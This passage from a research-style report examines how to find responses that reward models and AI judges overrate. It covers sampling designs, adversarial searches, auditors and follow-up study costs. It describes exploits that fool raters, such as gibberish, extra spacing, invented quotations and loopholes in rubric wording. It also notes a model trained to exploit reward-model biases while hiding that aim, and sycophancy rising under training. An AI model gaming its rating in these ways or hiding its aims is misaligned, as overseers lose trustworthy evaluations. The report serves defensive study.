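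Partial correction also leaves more errors under strong optimization pressure. With 64 envelope labels, the error rate fell from 6.4% to 4.5% at β = 1 and from 89.5% to 47.3% at β = 8.

### Labeling the optimized model's own responses

Sampling from the envelope requires an optimized model, and a developer could more simply label that model's responses as they come. Dandapanthula and colleagues compared this approach with the other two options. The clinical results below are for 64 training updates. The last row comes from a simulation with four bad outputs that the judge overrated to different degrees. Without any correction, the regret in that simulation was about 4.

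| Measure | Base-model labels | Optimized-model labels | Envelope labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes: severe fabrications out of 192 | 29 | 1 | 4 |
| Clinical notes: quality | 0.589 | 0.680 | 0.666 |
| Clinical notes: unsupported claims per note | 6.7 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Trivia: error rate after 256 labels | 33.5% | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| Trivia: draws to label every answer | over 14,000 | 1,055 | 450 |
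| Simulation: regret after 64 labels | about 4 | over 3.4 | under 0.2 |

For the clinical notes, the simpler method of using optimized-model labels did at least as well as using envelope labels. The difference in quality was within the range of chance, and the simpler method resulted in fewer unsupported claims. But the sampler's target was to accept 80% of the optimized model's notes, so the two methods drew from very similar distributions and chose the same note 17 times out of 24. The experiment supports labeling what optimization produces, but it barely tests whether the envelope's extra weight on rare responses is useful.

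The simulation does test that, with four bad outputs rated 8, 5, 3 and 1.5 and good outputs rated 0. The base model gives a bad output 1% of the time. With β = 2, the optimized model gives the most overrated output more than 99% of the time, so nearly all the labels go to that output. Those labels correct its rating, but according to the formula, training against the corrected rating would then produce the second most overrated output about 96% of the time. Taking half the labels from the base model and half from the optimized model doesn't solve this, because neither model produces the other three bad outputs often enough. The envelope spreads its labels over all the rare outputs, so it finds all four errors.

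Labelling the optimized model's responses can also miss good answers that the judge underrates. Training makes the model stop producing such answers, so nobody checks them. Labelling the base model's responses would easily reveal this mistake. Sampling from the envelope can reveal it too, because the envelope restores some weight to answers that the optimized model no longer produces.

A developer who expects one dominant error, or several of similar size, has little reason to use the envelope. But nobody knows beforehand whether the errors will fit either pattern.

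#### Cheaper sources of correction

It may be possible to correct the rating without collecting new labels. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reuse people's comparisons of base-model responses. They retrain the reward model several times during training, giving more weight to comparisons between responses that the language model has become more likely to produce. This method beat standard training on a summarization task and a chatbot task.

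The method can only reweight responses that are already in the data, so it cannot reveal overrated answers if the comparisons contain none. Ackermann and colleagues' bound on the reward model's error also grows in proportion to the largest weight, for much the same reason that random follow-ups lose precision when a developer reweights them to match a heavily optimized model.

Another source is the output of stronger models, which Zhang and colleagues used to refine their medical rubrics because the base model produces too few excellent responses. Refining the rubrics on two responses from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite raised the trained model's win rate by 0.7 percentage points, while using two from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it by 4.8 points. Good examples help a rating separate excellent answers from decent ones, but they are less likely to contain the mistakes that training would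 amplify in a weaker model.

#### Repeating the process

Finding only the largest error matters less if the developer can repeat the labelling. In the simulated example, a second round of labelling the optimized model's outputs would reveal the second error, and a third round would probably reveal the third. Developers already do something similar in *iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), where they collect new comparisons on the latest model's responses, retrain the reward model, and optimize again.

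Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied four rounds of RLHF with a small language model. A much larger reward model simulated people's preferences, and each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts. The gap between the trained reward model's scores and the simulated preferences narrowed with each round. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

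Keeping every round's comparisons and restarting from the base model each time gave the best results. Continuing from the previous round's model was riskier, because a model that had already heavily exploited the rating was hard to repair. This is a reason to correct the rating before a long training run, whichever responses the developer labels.

Repetition is also slow if the labels have to be real outcomes. If it takes two months to learn whether advice was good, four rounds take at least eight months, and in every round someone has to receive answers from a model that may have become worse. Expert labels would avoid both problems if the experts can recognize bad advice before anyone acts on it.

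## The case for searching for highly approved, low-benefit responses

If the base model produces some failure once in a million answers, there is about a 90% chance that a pool of 100,000 recent responses doesn't contain it. In that case, no sample from the pool would find it, whether drawn at random or by rating quantile. Supporters of adversarial search would look for the failure directly, by constructing responses that get high ratings but do people little good. One confirmed case is enough to prove that a high rating doesn't guarantee much benefit.

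Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, trained language models to produce meaningless text that a top-ranked reward model would score highly. They used two methods, and 97.6% of the texts from one and 100% from the other outscored GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. Random gibberish never outscored those answers, so sampling it would not have revealed the problem.

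Search also seems to add the most where ordinary testing finds few problems. *CART* (2026) compared fixed test prompts for chatbots with a search that adapted those prompts. The gap between the two was largest where the fixed prompts had produced almost no failures.

### A stand-in for the outcome

A search needs feedback on every attempt. In the gibberish experiment, each training update used scores for 512 responses. If each score were an outcome follow-up, one update would use about half of a 1,000-person budget and take two months. The searcher therefore needs a *stand-in* for low benefit that can be measured quickly and without follow-up, and can save the follow-ups to confirm what the search finds.

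In mathematics, the stand-in for benefit can be nearly perfect. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) trains a generator to turn correct reasoning steps into incorrect ones that a reward model still accepts, and whether the steps are actually valid determines whether the generator or the reward model wins. Career advice has no set of correct answers to check against, so a searcher has to rely on a weaker stand-in, such as a second reward model or an AI judge.

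Some suspected problems are also harder to confirm than others. An expert can look up a salary figure to confirm that it was invented. If the suspected harm is to someone's well-being, one unhappy user proves little, so the developer needs a comparison group. That means giving some people answers the developer already suspects are bad, which may not be acceptable.

### Making two reward models disagree

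The method in Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, called Adv-RM, uses a second reward model as the stand-in. It trains a language model to write responses that the target reward model scores highly and the second one scores very low. Let R₁ be the target's score, R₂ the second model's score, and T the average R₁ of ordinary responses to the same prompt. The language model's reward is

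R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ is above T, and R₁ minus a large constant otherwise.

The constant makes any response below the threshold score lower than any response above it, so the language model first has to reach the threshold. It can then increase its reward mostly by lowering R₂, because the researchers set λ between 8 and 12. They had considered rewarding disagreement alone, but two reward models can give an excellent answer different scores. In their tests, weighting the two scores equally cut the success rate from 93% to 16%, and removing the threshold cut it to zero.

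A filter then keeps a response only if R₁ is above T and R₁ − λR₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary responses.

Disagreement between two reward models was a useful proxy for low quality only when it was extreme. In a simulation where a larger reward model represented true human preferences, the correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05 for ordinary responses and −0.70 for the adversarial model's responses. Selecting ordinary responses for follow-up based on disagreement would therefore be little better than selecting them at random.

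Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three leading reward models and checked whether the responses they found were really bad. They paired each one with another response that the attacked model had scored lower. Four people judged 50 pairs per method without knowing which method had produced which response, and two language models judged a larger set. The table gives the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the lower-scored response.

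| Target reward model | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Training against the target for too long did much worse, with people confirming only 18% to 24% of the pairs. One reward model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. These flaws are obvious to a reader, so the experiment shows that search can find responses that a reward model overrates, but not that it can find ones that people overrate.

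The researchers repaired the reward model by adding about 1,000 pairs to its training data, each marking an ordinary response as better than a find, and retraining it from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Language models trained against the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps before quality fell, though their best performance rose only slightly in the simulation. Adding more finds made results worse, probably because the finds were too alike. The process took three times as much computation as ordinary training.

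### Steering a badly trained model

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, do without a second reward model. Their stand-in is where a response comes from: if a model has learned to give bad answers, its answers are probably bad. To find overrated responses, the method works as follows:

1. Take a set of human comparisons, swap the preferred and rejected responses, and train a language model on the result. This model favors the kind of answer people rejected.
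2. Have it write a response one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, list its five likeliest next tokens.
3. Score the unfinished response with each of the five added, using the reward model under test. Choose the token with the best combination of reward and likelihood, which keeps the text readable.
4. Keep the finished response if it scores above the answer that people preferred for the same prompt.
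5. Add it to the training data as the worse response of a pair, and retrain the reward model.

The reverse procedure steers a well-trained model toward low scores and finds good answers that the reward model underrates. Pathmanathan and Huang tested both versions on two sets of comparisons about harmful requests, and used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to check whether the responses were still as harmful or harmless as intended.

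The method beat random edits and prompted rewrites at finding underrated responses. It was only about as good as those simpler methods at finding overrated ones, which matter more here. When it considered ten or more tokens at each step, it found more overrated responses, but they were less readable.

The search results used in retraining came from only the 5% of comparisons that the reward model had judged correctly with the most confidence. On average, the retrained model handled padding, repetition and misspellings better, but its accuracy on ordinary comparisons fell slightly, from 68.8% to 67.0% on one dataset and from 63.3% to 62.7% on the other.

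One of the published examples shows a weakness in the stand-in. The prompt asks how to steal personal data, and the search found a misspelled answer that scores 6.0, compared with 3.4 for the answer people preferred. Both answers explain how to steal the data, so retraining on this pair would teach the reward model to penalize misspellings while still rewarding help with a crime.

### Searching for kinds of flaw

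A developer needs to know what kind of response the rating overvalues, so a single overrated response is of limited use. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, search for traits that a reward model favors and an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, disfavors. A language model reads sampled responses with their scores and suggests traits that might explain the high scores. Other models rewrite responses to add or remove each trait while changing as little else as possible, and the reward model and the judge compare the versions. The search keeps the most promising traits, and a language model proposes variations on them for the next round.

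The search produced 17 candidate traits for a leading reward model, and 10 held up on new prompts. One was putting three spaces between words. The search started toward that trait from a single sampled response containing a typo, which led to the suggestion "contains typos." The reward model gave typos lower scores, but two rounds later the search reached extra spacing, which the model scored higher.

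More worryingly, the reward model also gave higher scores to answers with an invented quotation from an official when users asked about events that never happened. The researchers then tested invented details in general and found that adding them raised the reward, but the judge preferred the version with them only 16% of the time.

Other searches look for loopholes in the rubrics that AI judges use to score answers. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a model write one answer that meets as many criteria as possible while being as useless as possible, and an honest answer without seeing the rubric. Nearly 99% of the AI-written rubrics counted as hackable, but the test was strict, since a rubric passed only if the honest answer outscored the useless one by at least 0.20. About a third of the 12,147 exploits contained wrong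 information that no criterion penalized, and another third relied on loosely worded criteria.

In *RubricArmor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition of a successful exploit. The response has to meet every rubric criterion, and a separate judge has to confirm that it has a serious defect. Another model then revises the rubric to catch the defect, and the search starts again. Scoring with the final rubrics identified the better of two responses 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for unrevised rubrics and 74.0% for the rubric-refining method from *Chasing the Tail*. Accuracy was 72.8% without the instruction to look for exploits, so the instruction itself seems to help.

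### How common is a find?

Finding an overrated response proves that one exists, but as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out about failures in general, finding one doesn't establish how often it occurs. Gibberish that a reward model scores highly may be text that no chatbot would ever write. Users would also give it a thumbs-down, so only the reward model, which predicts their approval, overrates it.

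Supporters of search can reply that the developer should measure how likely the base model is to produce each response the search finds. To do this, the developer has to describe the kind of response, write an automatic check for it, and count how often it appears in fresh responses to suitable prompts. The probability of the exact text doesn't help, because any particular 300-word answer is extremely unlikely even if similar answers are common. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) calls the share of responses to one prompt that show a given behavior the *elicitation probability*, and reports that for many prompts it is below 1% but above zero. Counting requires no outcome follow-up. If the kind of response doesn't appear in 10,000 draws, its rate is probably below 3 in 10,000.

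For rarer responses, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling. The developer samples responses from a *proposal model* that produces the unwanted behavior more often, then reweights the results to match the original model. This works only if the proposal model fails in the same ways as the original, so a model trained by Adv-RM to write gibberish would be a poor choice for measuring flattery.

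*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) breaks a rare event into stages. If 10% of cases pass a mild threshold, 10% of those pass a stricter one, and so on, four stages reach an event with a probability of one in 10,000. Each stage needs only enough samples to estimate a 10% rate.

The developer can then repeat the count on a lightly optimized model. A kind of response that rises from one in a million to one in 10,000 after a short training run should be followed up before one whose rate hasn't changed. The base model's rate isn't enough on its own to set this order. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding problems and found that an exploit with a higher starting rate sometimes took longer to become dominant. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that training may never teach a model some of the traits they found.

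### Errors in the stand-in

Because a search optimizes against its stand-in for benefit, it exploits the stand-in's mistakes, just as training exploits mistakes in the rating. With λ = 10, Adv-RM's objective improves as much when the second model's score falls by one point as when the target's rises by ten, whether or not the second model is right. A good answer that the second model badly underrates would therefore look like an excellent find. Follow-ups or expert checks would expose these false alarms but would use part of the budget.

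The results of such a search can't show which bad responses it missed. Bukharin and colleagues say that Adv-RM may miss a bad response if every reward model scores it highly. This is a serious problem for advice, because reward models trained on immediate approval are all likely to favor flattery.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared Adv-RM with a different stand-in, an *auditor* that uses the reward model's internal activity to estimate whether a high score is deserved. One language model is trained to get high scores without being detected by the auditor, while the auditor is trained to detect it. During ordinary training, the auditor then reduces the reward for responses whose high scores seem undeserved. Training Llama 3.1 8B on ratings raised its rate of sycophantic answers from 34% to 68%. The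 rate was 48% with Adv-RM and 36% with the auditor. The researchers attribute Adv-RM's weaker result to biases that both of its reward models had learned from the same data.

The auditor was also better than GPT-4, acting as a judge, at telling deserved high scores from undeserved ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the auditor gave good responses an average of 0.89 and exploitative ones 0.21, while GPT-4 averaged 0.78 and 0.34. But an auditor trained on sycophancy or excessive length was little better than guessing at detecting cheating on code, so it may not recognize an unfamiliar kind of exploit.

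More recent judges range from rather unreliable to very good. *RH-Detect* (2026) tested how well off-the-shelf language models spot exploits in open-ended tasks. The chance that a model rated a random exploit as more suspicious than a random honest response ranged from 82% to 96%.

Even a good judge can waste many follow-ups on good responses if bad ones are rare among the candidates. Suppose a judge flags 90% of bad responses and 5% of good ones. If one candidate in 1,000 is bad, fewer than 2% of the flagged responses will be bad. Search raises this share by producing candidates that are much more likely to be bad.

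All these stand-ins are based on the text or on how the reward model responds to it. They can catch invented facts, empty answers and obvious flattery. But encouraging, accurate advice that leads someone unsuited to start-ups to join one could pass every one of them. For harms that appear only in people's lives, a search can suggest candidates only if someone already has some idea what harmful advice looks like.

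### When a search finds nothing

A failed search is reassuring only if it would probably have found a flaw that was there. Let q₁ be the chance that the search reports a serious flaw when the rating has one, and q₀ the chance that it reports one when the rating doesn't. By Bayes' rule, finding nothing multiplies the odds of a serious flaw by

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance of a flaw and runs a search with q₀ = 0.05. If q₁ is 0.5, finding nothing lowers that probability to only 34%. If q₁ is 0.95, it falls to 5%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes a similar argument about safety tests and warns against counting the attempts in an adaptive search as independent trials. If a search program never tries flattery, its results provide no evidence about flattery, even after ten thousand attempts.

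Adv-RM stopped succeeding after two rounds, but this shows only that the reward model resists Adv-RM. A different search might still succeed. Anthropic has published a language model deliberately trained to exploit reward models' biases and hide that aim. Neither automated red-teaming nor simple methods that used only the model's inputs and outputs revealed the aim.

The best way to address this problem is to plant flaws and see whether the search finds them. A developer could modify a copy of the reward model so that it overrates ten kinds of bad response, then run the search without revealing what they are. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes some suitable kinds, including fluent answers to the wrong question and answers that discuss a problem without solving it. If the search finds eight of the ten, its estimated hit rate is 80%, with a 95% interval from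 about 44% to 97%.

Wang and colleagues ran a test like this on the first step of their method, where a language model suggests traits. They artificially raised a reward model's scores for responses with bulleted lists, section headers or openings such as "Sure," and lowered the judge's scores by the same amount. The language model often suggested the right trait even when random noise nearly hid the effect, but it usually needed a reasonable number of responses both with and without the trait. A search that gets its ideas from sampled responses therefore partly shares the weakness of sampling, although later rounds can reach traits that no sample contained, as they did with the triple spaces.

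*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) withholds the bonus scores for planted biases and the reference labels from its detector. The detector has to infer the exploits from the prompts, responses, rubrics and visible scores. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) builds known exploits into test environments so that a program can detect with certainty when a model uses one.

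People can only plant flaws they have thought of. A search may find eight out of ten of these and do much worse on a kind of bad advice nobody has imagined, so the measured hit rate is probably an upper limit. The rate is most useful for comparing searches, or for discovering that a search is too weak for us to conclude anything when it finds no flaws.

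## How many follow-ups each design needs

The right design depends on whether one follow-up is enough to recognize an overrated response. Apart from the published figures, the numbers below come from standard formulas applied to the running example. In that example, one response in a thousand is overrated, and every overrated response gets the top rating.

A study has three separate costs:

total cost = (cost of generating × responses generated) + (cost of rating × responses rated) + (cost of a follow-up × follow-ups).

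Suppose generating and rating a response together cost one cent, and a follow-up costs $20. A developer could then generate and rate 2,000 responses for the price of one follow-up.

### When one follow-up is enough

If a share q of the responses sent for follow-up are overrated, then k follow-ups miss all of them with probability (1 − q)ᵏ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the developer sets this to 0.05, which gives

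k = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q),

or about 3/q when q is small. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* uses the same equation for side effects that no patient in a small medical study experiences.

| Design | Share overrated (q) | Follow-ups needed | Responses generated | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.1% | 2,995 | 2,995 | $59,900 |
| Top 1% of ratings | 10% | 29 | 2,900 | $610 |
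| Best-of-64 | 6.2% | 47 | 3,008 | $970 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 63% | 3 | 3,000 | $90 |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* also gives 2,995 trials for a failure rate of one in 1,000, and 29,956 for one in 10,000. A rate of one in 1,000 is realistic for some problems. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a study would need about 3,900 random follow-ups to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

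All four designs need about 3,000 generated responses, because the model has to produce an overrated response before best-of-n selection can pick it, and that takes about the same number of draws however the developer groups them. Selection only reduces how many responses the developer has to follow up. At $0.01 per generated response and $20 per follow-up, the total cost is about 3,000 × ($0.01 + $20/n), so raising n much beyond 2,000 saves little.

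The figure of 2,900 for the top 1% applies if the developer already knows the cutoff for each prompt. A developer who has to find the cutoffs by drawing 1,000 responses to each of 29 prompts would generate 29,000 responses, which would still cost only $290.

Some sampling methods require fewer responses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* samples from a model that gives harmful answers more often. Its estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and periodically shifts effort toward unfinished responses that seem likely to end in the rare event.

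Both methods rely on an automatic judge to score every finished response. They reduce the compute used for generation, which already takes little compute here. If each score required a follow-up, 500 responses to a single prompt would use half of a 1,000-person follow-up budget.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* extrapolates from smaller tests instead of sampling until a failure appears. Extrapolation would fail in the running example, where outcomes keep improving until the top 0.1%.

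#### Checking a repair

Showing that a repair has made overrated responses less common takes far more follow-ups than finding a single overrated response. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall in a failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, using a two-sided 5% test, takes about 4,670 trials per group. By the same formula, detecting a fall from 0.1% to 0.05% would take about 47,000 random follow-ups per group.

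The difference is much easier to detect with best-of-1,000. Halving the base rate would reduce the share of overrated winners from 63% to 39%, and detecting that drop would take about 65 follow-ups per group.

#### False alarms

Experts also make mistakes. If an expert wrongly flags 1% of good responses, a random sample of 2,995 would produce about 30 false alarms and three real problems. A sample of 29 responses from the top 1% would produce about three real problems and probably no false alarms. When false alarms are common, no individual result is convincing, so the developer has to compare groups.

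### When only averages differ

Suppose the developer can detect harm from overrated responses only by comparing average outcomes between two groups. One group gets responses chosen by the rating. The other gets responses chosen the same way, except that ordinary responses replace the overrated ones.

If outcomes have a standard deviation of 1 and there are k people in each group, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/k). A two-sided 5% test needs a difference of 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of reaching that threshold, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors, or 2.80 in total. If a share q of the responses are overrated and each is d standard deviations worse than its replacement, the true difference is qd. Setting qd = 2.80 × √(2/k) gives

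k = 2 × 2.80² / (qd)² ≈ 15.7/(qd)².

*Biomarker-Guided Non-Adaptive Trial Designs in Phase II and Phase III* (Antoniou, Kolamunnage-Dona and Jorgensen, 2017) gives the same formula for medical trials that select patients using an imperfect test. In these trials, q is the share of selected patients who really have the relevant biological marker, and the treatment does nothing for the others.

| Design | Follow-ups per arm, d = 1 | Responses generated per arm, d = 1 | d in the running example | Follow-ups per arm with that d |
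|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 15.7 million | 15.7 million | 1.0 | 15.7 million |
| Top 1% of ratings | 1,570 | 157,000 | 2.35 | 280 |
| Best-of-64 | 4,100 | 260,000 | 2.2 | 870 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 40 | 40,000 | 2.6 | under 10 |

The last two columns account for the good response that an overrated winner displaces. The best ordinary response among 64 has an average outcome of 1.17, so replacing it with one that averages −1 lowers the average outcome by about 2.2 standard deviations.

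Numbers as large as 15.7 million people per arm have a precedent in advertising research. Lewis and Rao (2015) analyzed 25 large field experiments, most of which reached millions of customers. The typical 95% confidence interval for the return on investment was still more than 100 percentage points wide, because people's spending varied so much compared with the cost of showing them an ad. Lewis and Rao concluded that an informative experiment could easily require more than 10 million person-weeks.

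#### Why rarity costs so much

When overrated responses become ten times rarer, the average harm becomes ten times smaller. Measuring it then takes 100 times as many people, because the standard error falls only with the square root of the sample size. The required sample is therefore proportional to 1/q², where q is the share of responses that are overrated. In the easier case, where an expert can recognize each overrated response, it is proportional to 1/q.

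Concentrating on a subgroup also saves far more participants in medical trials when the subgroup is rare. Antoniou and colleagues calculate that if a treatment works for only half of patients, a trial restricted to those patients needs a quarter as many participants. Wang, Fotenos and colleagues (2022), in *Theranostics approach in drug development*, find that the saving shrinks to about 19% when the treatment works for 90% of patients.

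Strong optimization also reduces the total number of candidates the developer has to generate. At moderate n, doubling n nearly doubles q, so the trial needs about a quarter as many people. Each person's answer requires twice as many candidates, but the total still falls by about half. In the running example, the total is lowest near n = 1,250. Beyond that, most winners are already overrated, so raising n further shrinks the trial too little to offset the extra candidates per person.

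These estimates assume that ordinary responses do no harm. Wang, Fotenos and colleagues also give a version of the calculation for treatments that partly work in the remaining patients. Under that version, if ordinary responses did 5% as much harm as overrated ones, a random-sample trial would need about 6,000 people per arm instead of 15.7 million. Ordinary responses could do that much harm if all of a chatbot's advice were slightly flattering. Random sampling is impractical only when the harm is rare, and a developer doesn't know in advance whether it is.

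#### Making each follow-up count

The choice of comparison group matters as much as its size. A trial comparing best-of-64 responses with ordinary ones would measure a gain of 1.04 standard deviations, but not the shortfall from the 1.17 that was possible. To measure that shortfall, the developer needs a second group whose responses are just as good but not overrated, and might get one by selecting responses with a corrected rating.

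That setup also allows a much smaller study. If someone would get the same answer under the original and corrected ratings, following up that person provides no information about the difference between the ratings. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) describes how companies handle this by analyzing only the users a change affected. If the corrected rating removes only overrated responses, it would change the best-of-64 winner for about 6% of people. The developer could randomize just those people and need only about 16 per arm with d = 1, instead of 4,100. This works only for errors that the developer already knows how to correct.

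Predictions of the outcome can also reduce the sample size, but not by much in this case. Kim shows that if cheap ratings have a correlation of ρ with expensive ones, estimating an average still takes at least 1 − ρ² times the original number of expensive ratings, however many cheap ones there are. In the running example, the correlation is 0.5 among ordinary responses, so the sample can shrink by at most 25%. Kim also warns that if a pilot study overestimates the correlation, the main study would be too small.

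*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) examines when it is worth choosing which items get an expensive rating. The benefit depends on how much the expensive ratings vary, how accurate the cheap ones are overall, and whether the cheap ratings' errors are concentrated in some kinds of response.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that unreliable outcome measures make effects look smaller, so trials need more people. If only 60% of the variation in a well-being score reflects real differences, the best-of-64 trial needs about 6,800 people per arm instead of 4,100.

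According to the same guidelines, small trials exaggerate the effects they find. With 500 people per arm and d = 1, a best-of-64 trial would have about a one-in-six chance of detecting the true loss of 0.062 standard deviations. The estimated loss would have to be at least 0.124, twice the true loss, to be statistically significant.

### When the assumptions change

The advantage of best-of-1,000 depends on overrated responses having the very highest ratings. Suppose that ordinary responses fill the top 0.5% of ratings, with the overrated ones just below them. Among a thousand candidates, at least one ordinary response nearly always beats the overrated ones, so only 0.4% of winners are overrated. That share peaks at about 7%, with around 180 candidates.

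In the earlier variant where all the overrated responses come from one prompt in a hundred, they can make up at most 1% of winners. The table shows both cases, with d = 1 and ratings ranked within each prompt.

| Design | Just below the top 0.5%: to see one | Just below the top 0.5%: per arm | In 1% of prompts: to see one | In 1% of prompts: per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 2,995 | 15.7 million | 2,995 | 15.7 million |
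| Top 1% of ratings | 29 | 1,570 | 299 | 157,000 |
| Best-of-64 | 65 | 7,700 | 299 | 157,000 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 709 | 880,000 | 299 | 157,000 |

Sampling the top 1% works well in the first case because it includes every response above the cutoff, not just winners. But if the developer plans to use best-of-1,000, it is good that these responses are rare among its winners. They are a problem for a developer who stops at n = 64, so at least one arm of the trial should use roughly the amount of optimization planned for release.

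In the second case, adding responses helps only if they come from new prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives the usual correction for related observations, dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of observations per group and ρ is the correlation within groups. With ten responses per prompt and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 follow-ups give about as much information as 526 independent ones.

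#### Several kinds of overrated response

Finding one kind of overrated response may not reveal the others. Suppose there are ten kinds, each making up one response in 10,000. To have a 95% chance of seeing all ten, a study needs about 53,000 follow-ups with random sampling, 530 with sampling from the top 1%, 850 with best-of-64, or 80 with best-of-1,000.

These figures assume that all ten kinds tie for the highest rating. If some kinds always outrank others, very strong optimization rarely selects the lowest-rated ones. At n = 10,000, the highest-rated kind would be selected 63% of the time, and the lowest-rated less than 0.01% of the time.

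A developer doesn't know how many kinds there are, but the results give some indication of whether any remain unseen. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, use an old estimator for software defects. If s kinds have each appeared exactly once in n reports, the estimated chance that the next report shows a new kind is s/n. Three such kinds in 300 follow-ups would give an estimate of 1%.

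The estimate s/n, which they call an upper bound, is one only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, it was below the true value nearly half the time. The estimate also describes only the population the developer sampled. An estimate from the top 1% applies to other responses in the top 1%, and one from a search program depends on which outputs the program searches.

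*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a true 95% bound on the chance that the next session will show a new kind of failure. The bound remains valid however often the developer checks it. In a test on real sessions with coding agents, which had 538 kinds of failure, it took an average of 3,045 labeled sessions to establish that this chance was below 10%. Using an AI judge and checking some of its answers reduced the number of careful labels to 896 but required 8,943 sessions.

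The bound also holds when testers oversample some tasks, if they know how much more likely each task was to appear in the test than in real use. A developer who sets the sampling rates in advance would know this.

#### Missing people and repeated checks

If people drop out at random, the developer can recruit more. With 20% dropout, 47 completed follow-ups require about 59 people. Dropout related to harm increases the number needed much more. If half of those who got overrated best-of-64 responses dropped out, but only 10% of the others did, the overrated share among completed follow-ups would fall from 6.2% to 3.5%. The trial would then need about 12,500 completed follow-ups per arm instead of 4,100, and the estimated harm would still be too low.

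A developer who checks results repeatedly and stops at the first significant difference will get more false positives. Zhou, Kroehl and colleagues (2023), in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, simulated experiments in which the two versions were equally good. The false-positive rate was about 5% with one check, 8% to 9% with two, and roughly 25% with 20. *O'Brien-Fleming boundaries*, which require much stronger evidence at early checks, kept the rate at about 5%. They increased the maximum sample by only 0.4% for two checks and 4.8% for 20.

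A developer who wants to check after every new result can use an *anytime-valid* test, which controls the false positive rate no matter how often they check. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) tested this on simulated surveys, checking after every ten respondents. By the end, the ordinary test had given a false positive in about 35% of the surveys, while the anytime-valid test stayed below 5%.

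*Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) notes that anytime-valid tests take longer than a fixed-size test when the experimenter already knows the effect size. When outcomes take two months to appear, a few planned checks are probably enough, and they are worth including so that a trial that is harming people can be stopped early.

None of this applies to a developer who only needs to find one recognizable overrated response and can stop as soon as it appears. Finding one takes an average of 16 follow-ups with best-of-64 sampling and 1,000 with random sampling.

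### Why search has no such formula

For the other designs, the developer can calculate q from an assumed rate and distribution of overrated responses, because the sampling rule is known. A search program has no fixed sampling rule. It may produce hundreds of overrated responses of one kind and none of another.

Let h be the probability that the search reaches a particular kind of overrated response, and v the share of the resulting candidates that are really overrated. If the candidates are independent, the chance of confirming at least one in k follow-ups is

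h × [1 − (1 − v)ᵏ].

With h = 0.8 and v = 0.5, five follow-ups give a 78% chance. More follow-ups can't raise it above 80%, because they can't reveal something the search didn't reach. If h is unknown, so is the number of follow-ups needed. If h is below 0.95, no number of follow-ups gives a 95% chance.

Running the search again helps only if the second run could succeed where the first one failed. With two independent runs at h = 0.8, at least one would reach the flaw 96% of the time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* requires a repeat to start fresh with a different operator or random seed. Even then, two runs of the same program may miss the same flaws.

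Searches can find failures with far fewer samples. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) trained a model to predict which starting conditions would make a simulated agent fail. Testing those conditions first cut the number of samples needed by a factor of 198 in one setting and 3,100 in another. The researchers could measure this saving because a simulator reveals a failure immediately. A developer looking for bad career advice can't assume the same saving.

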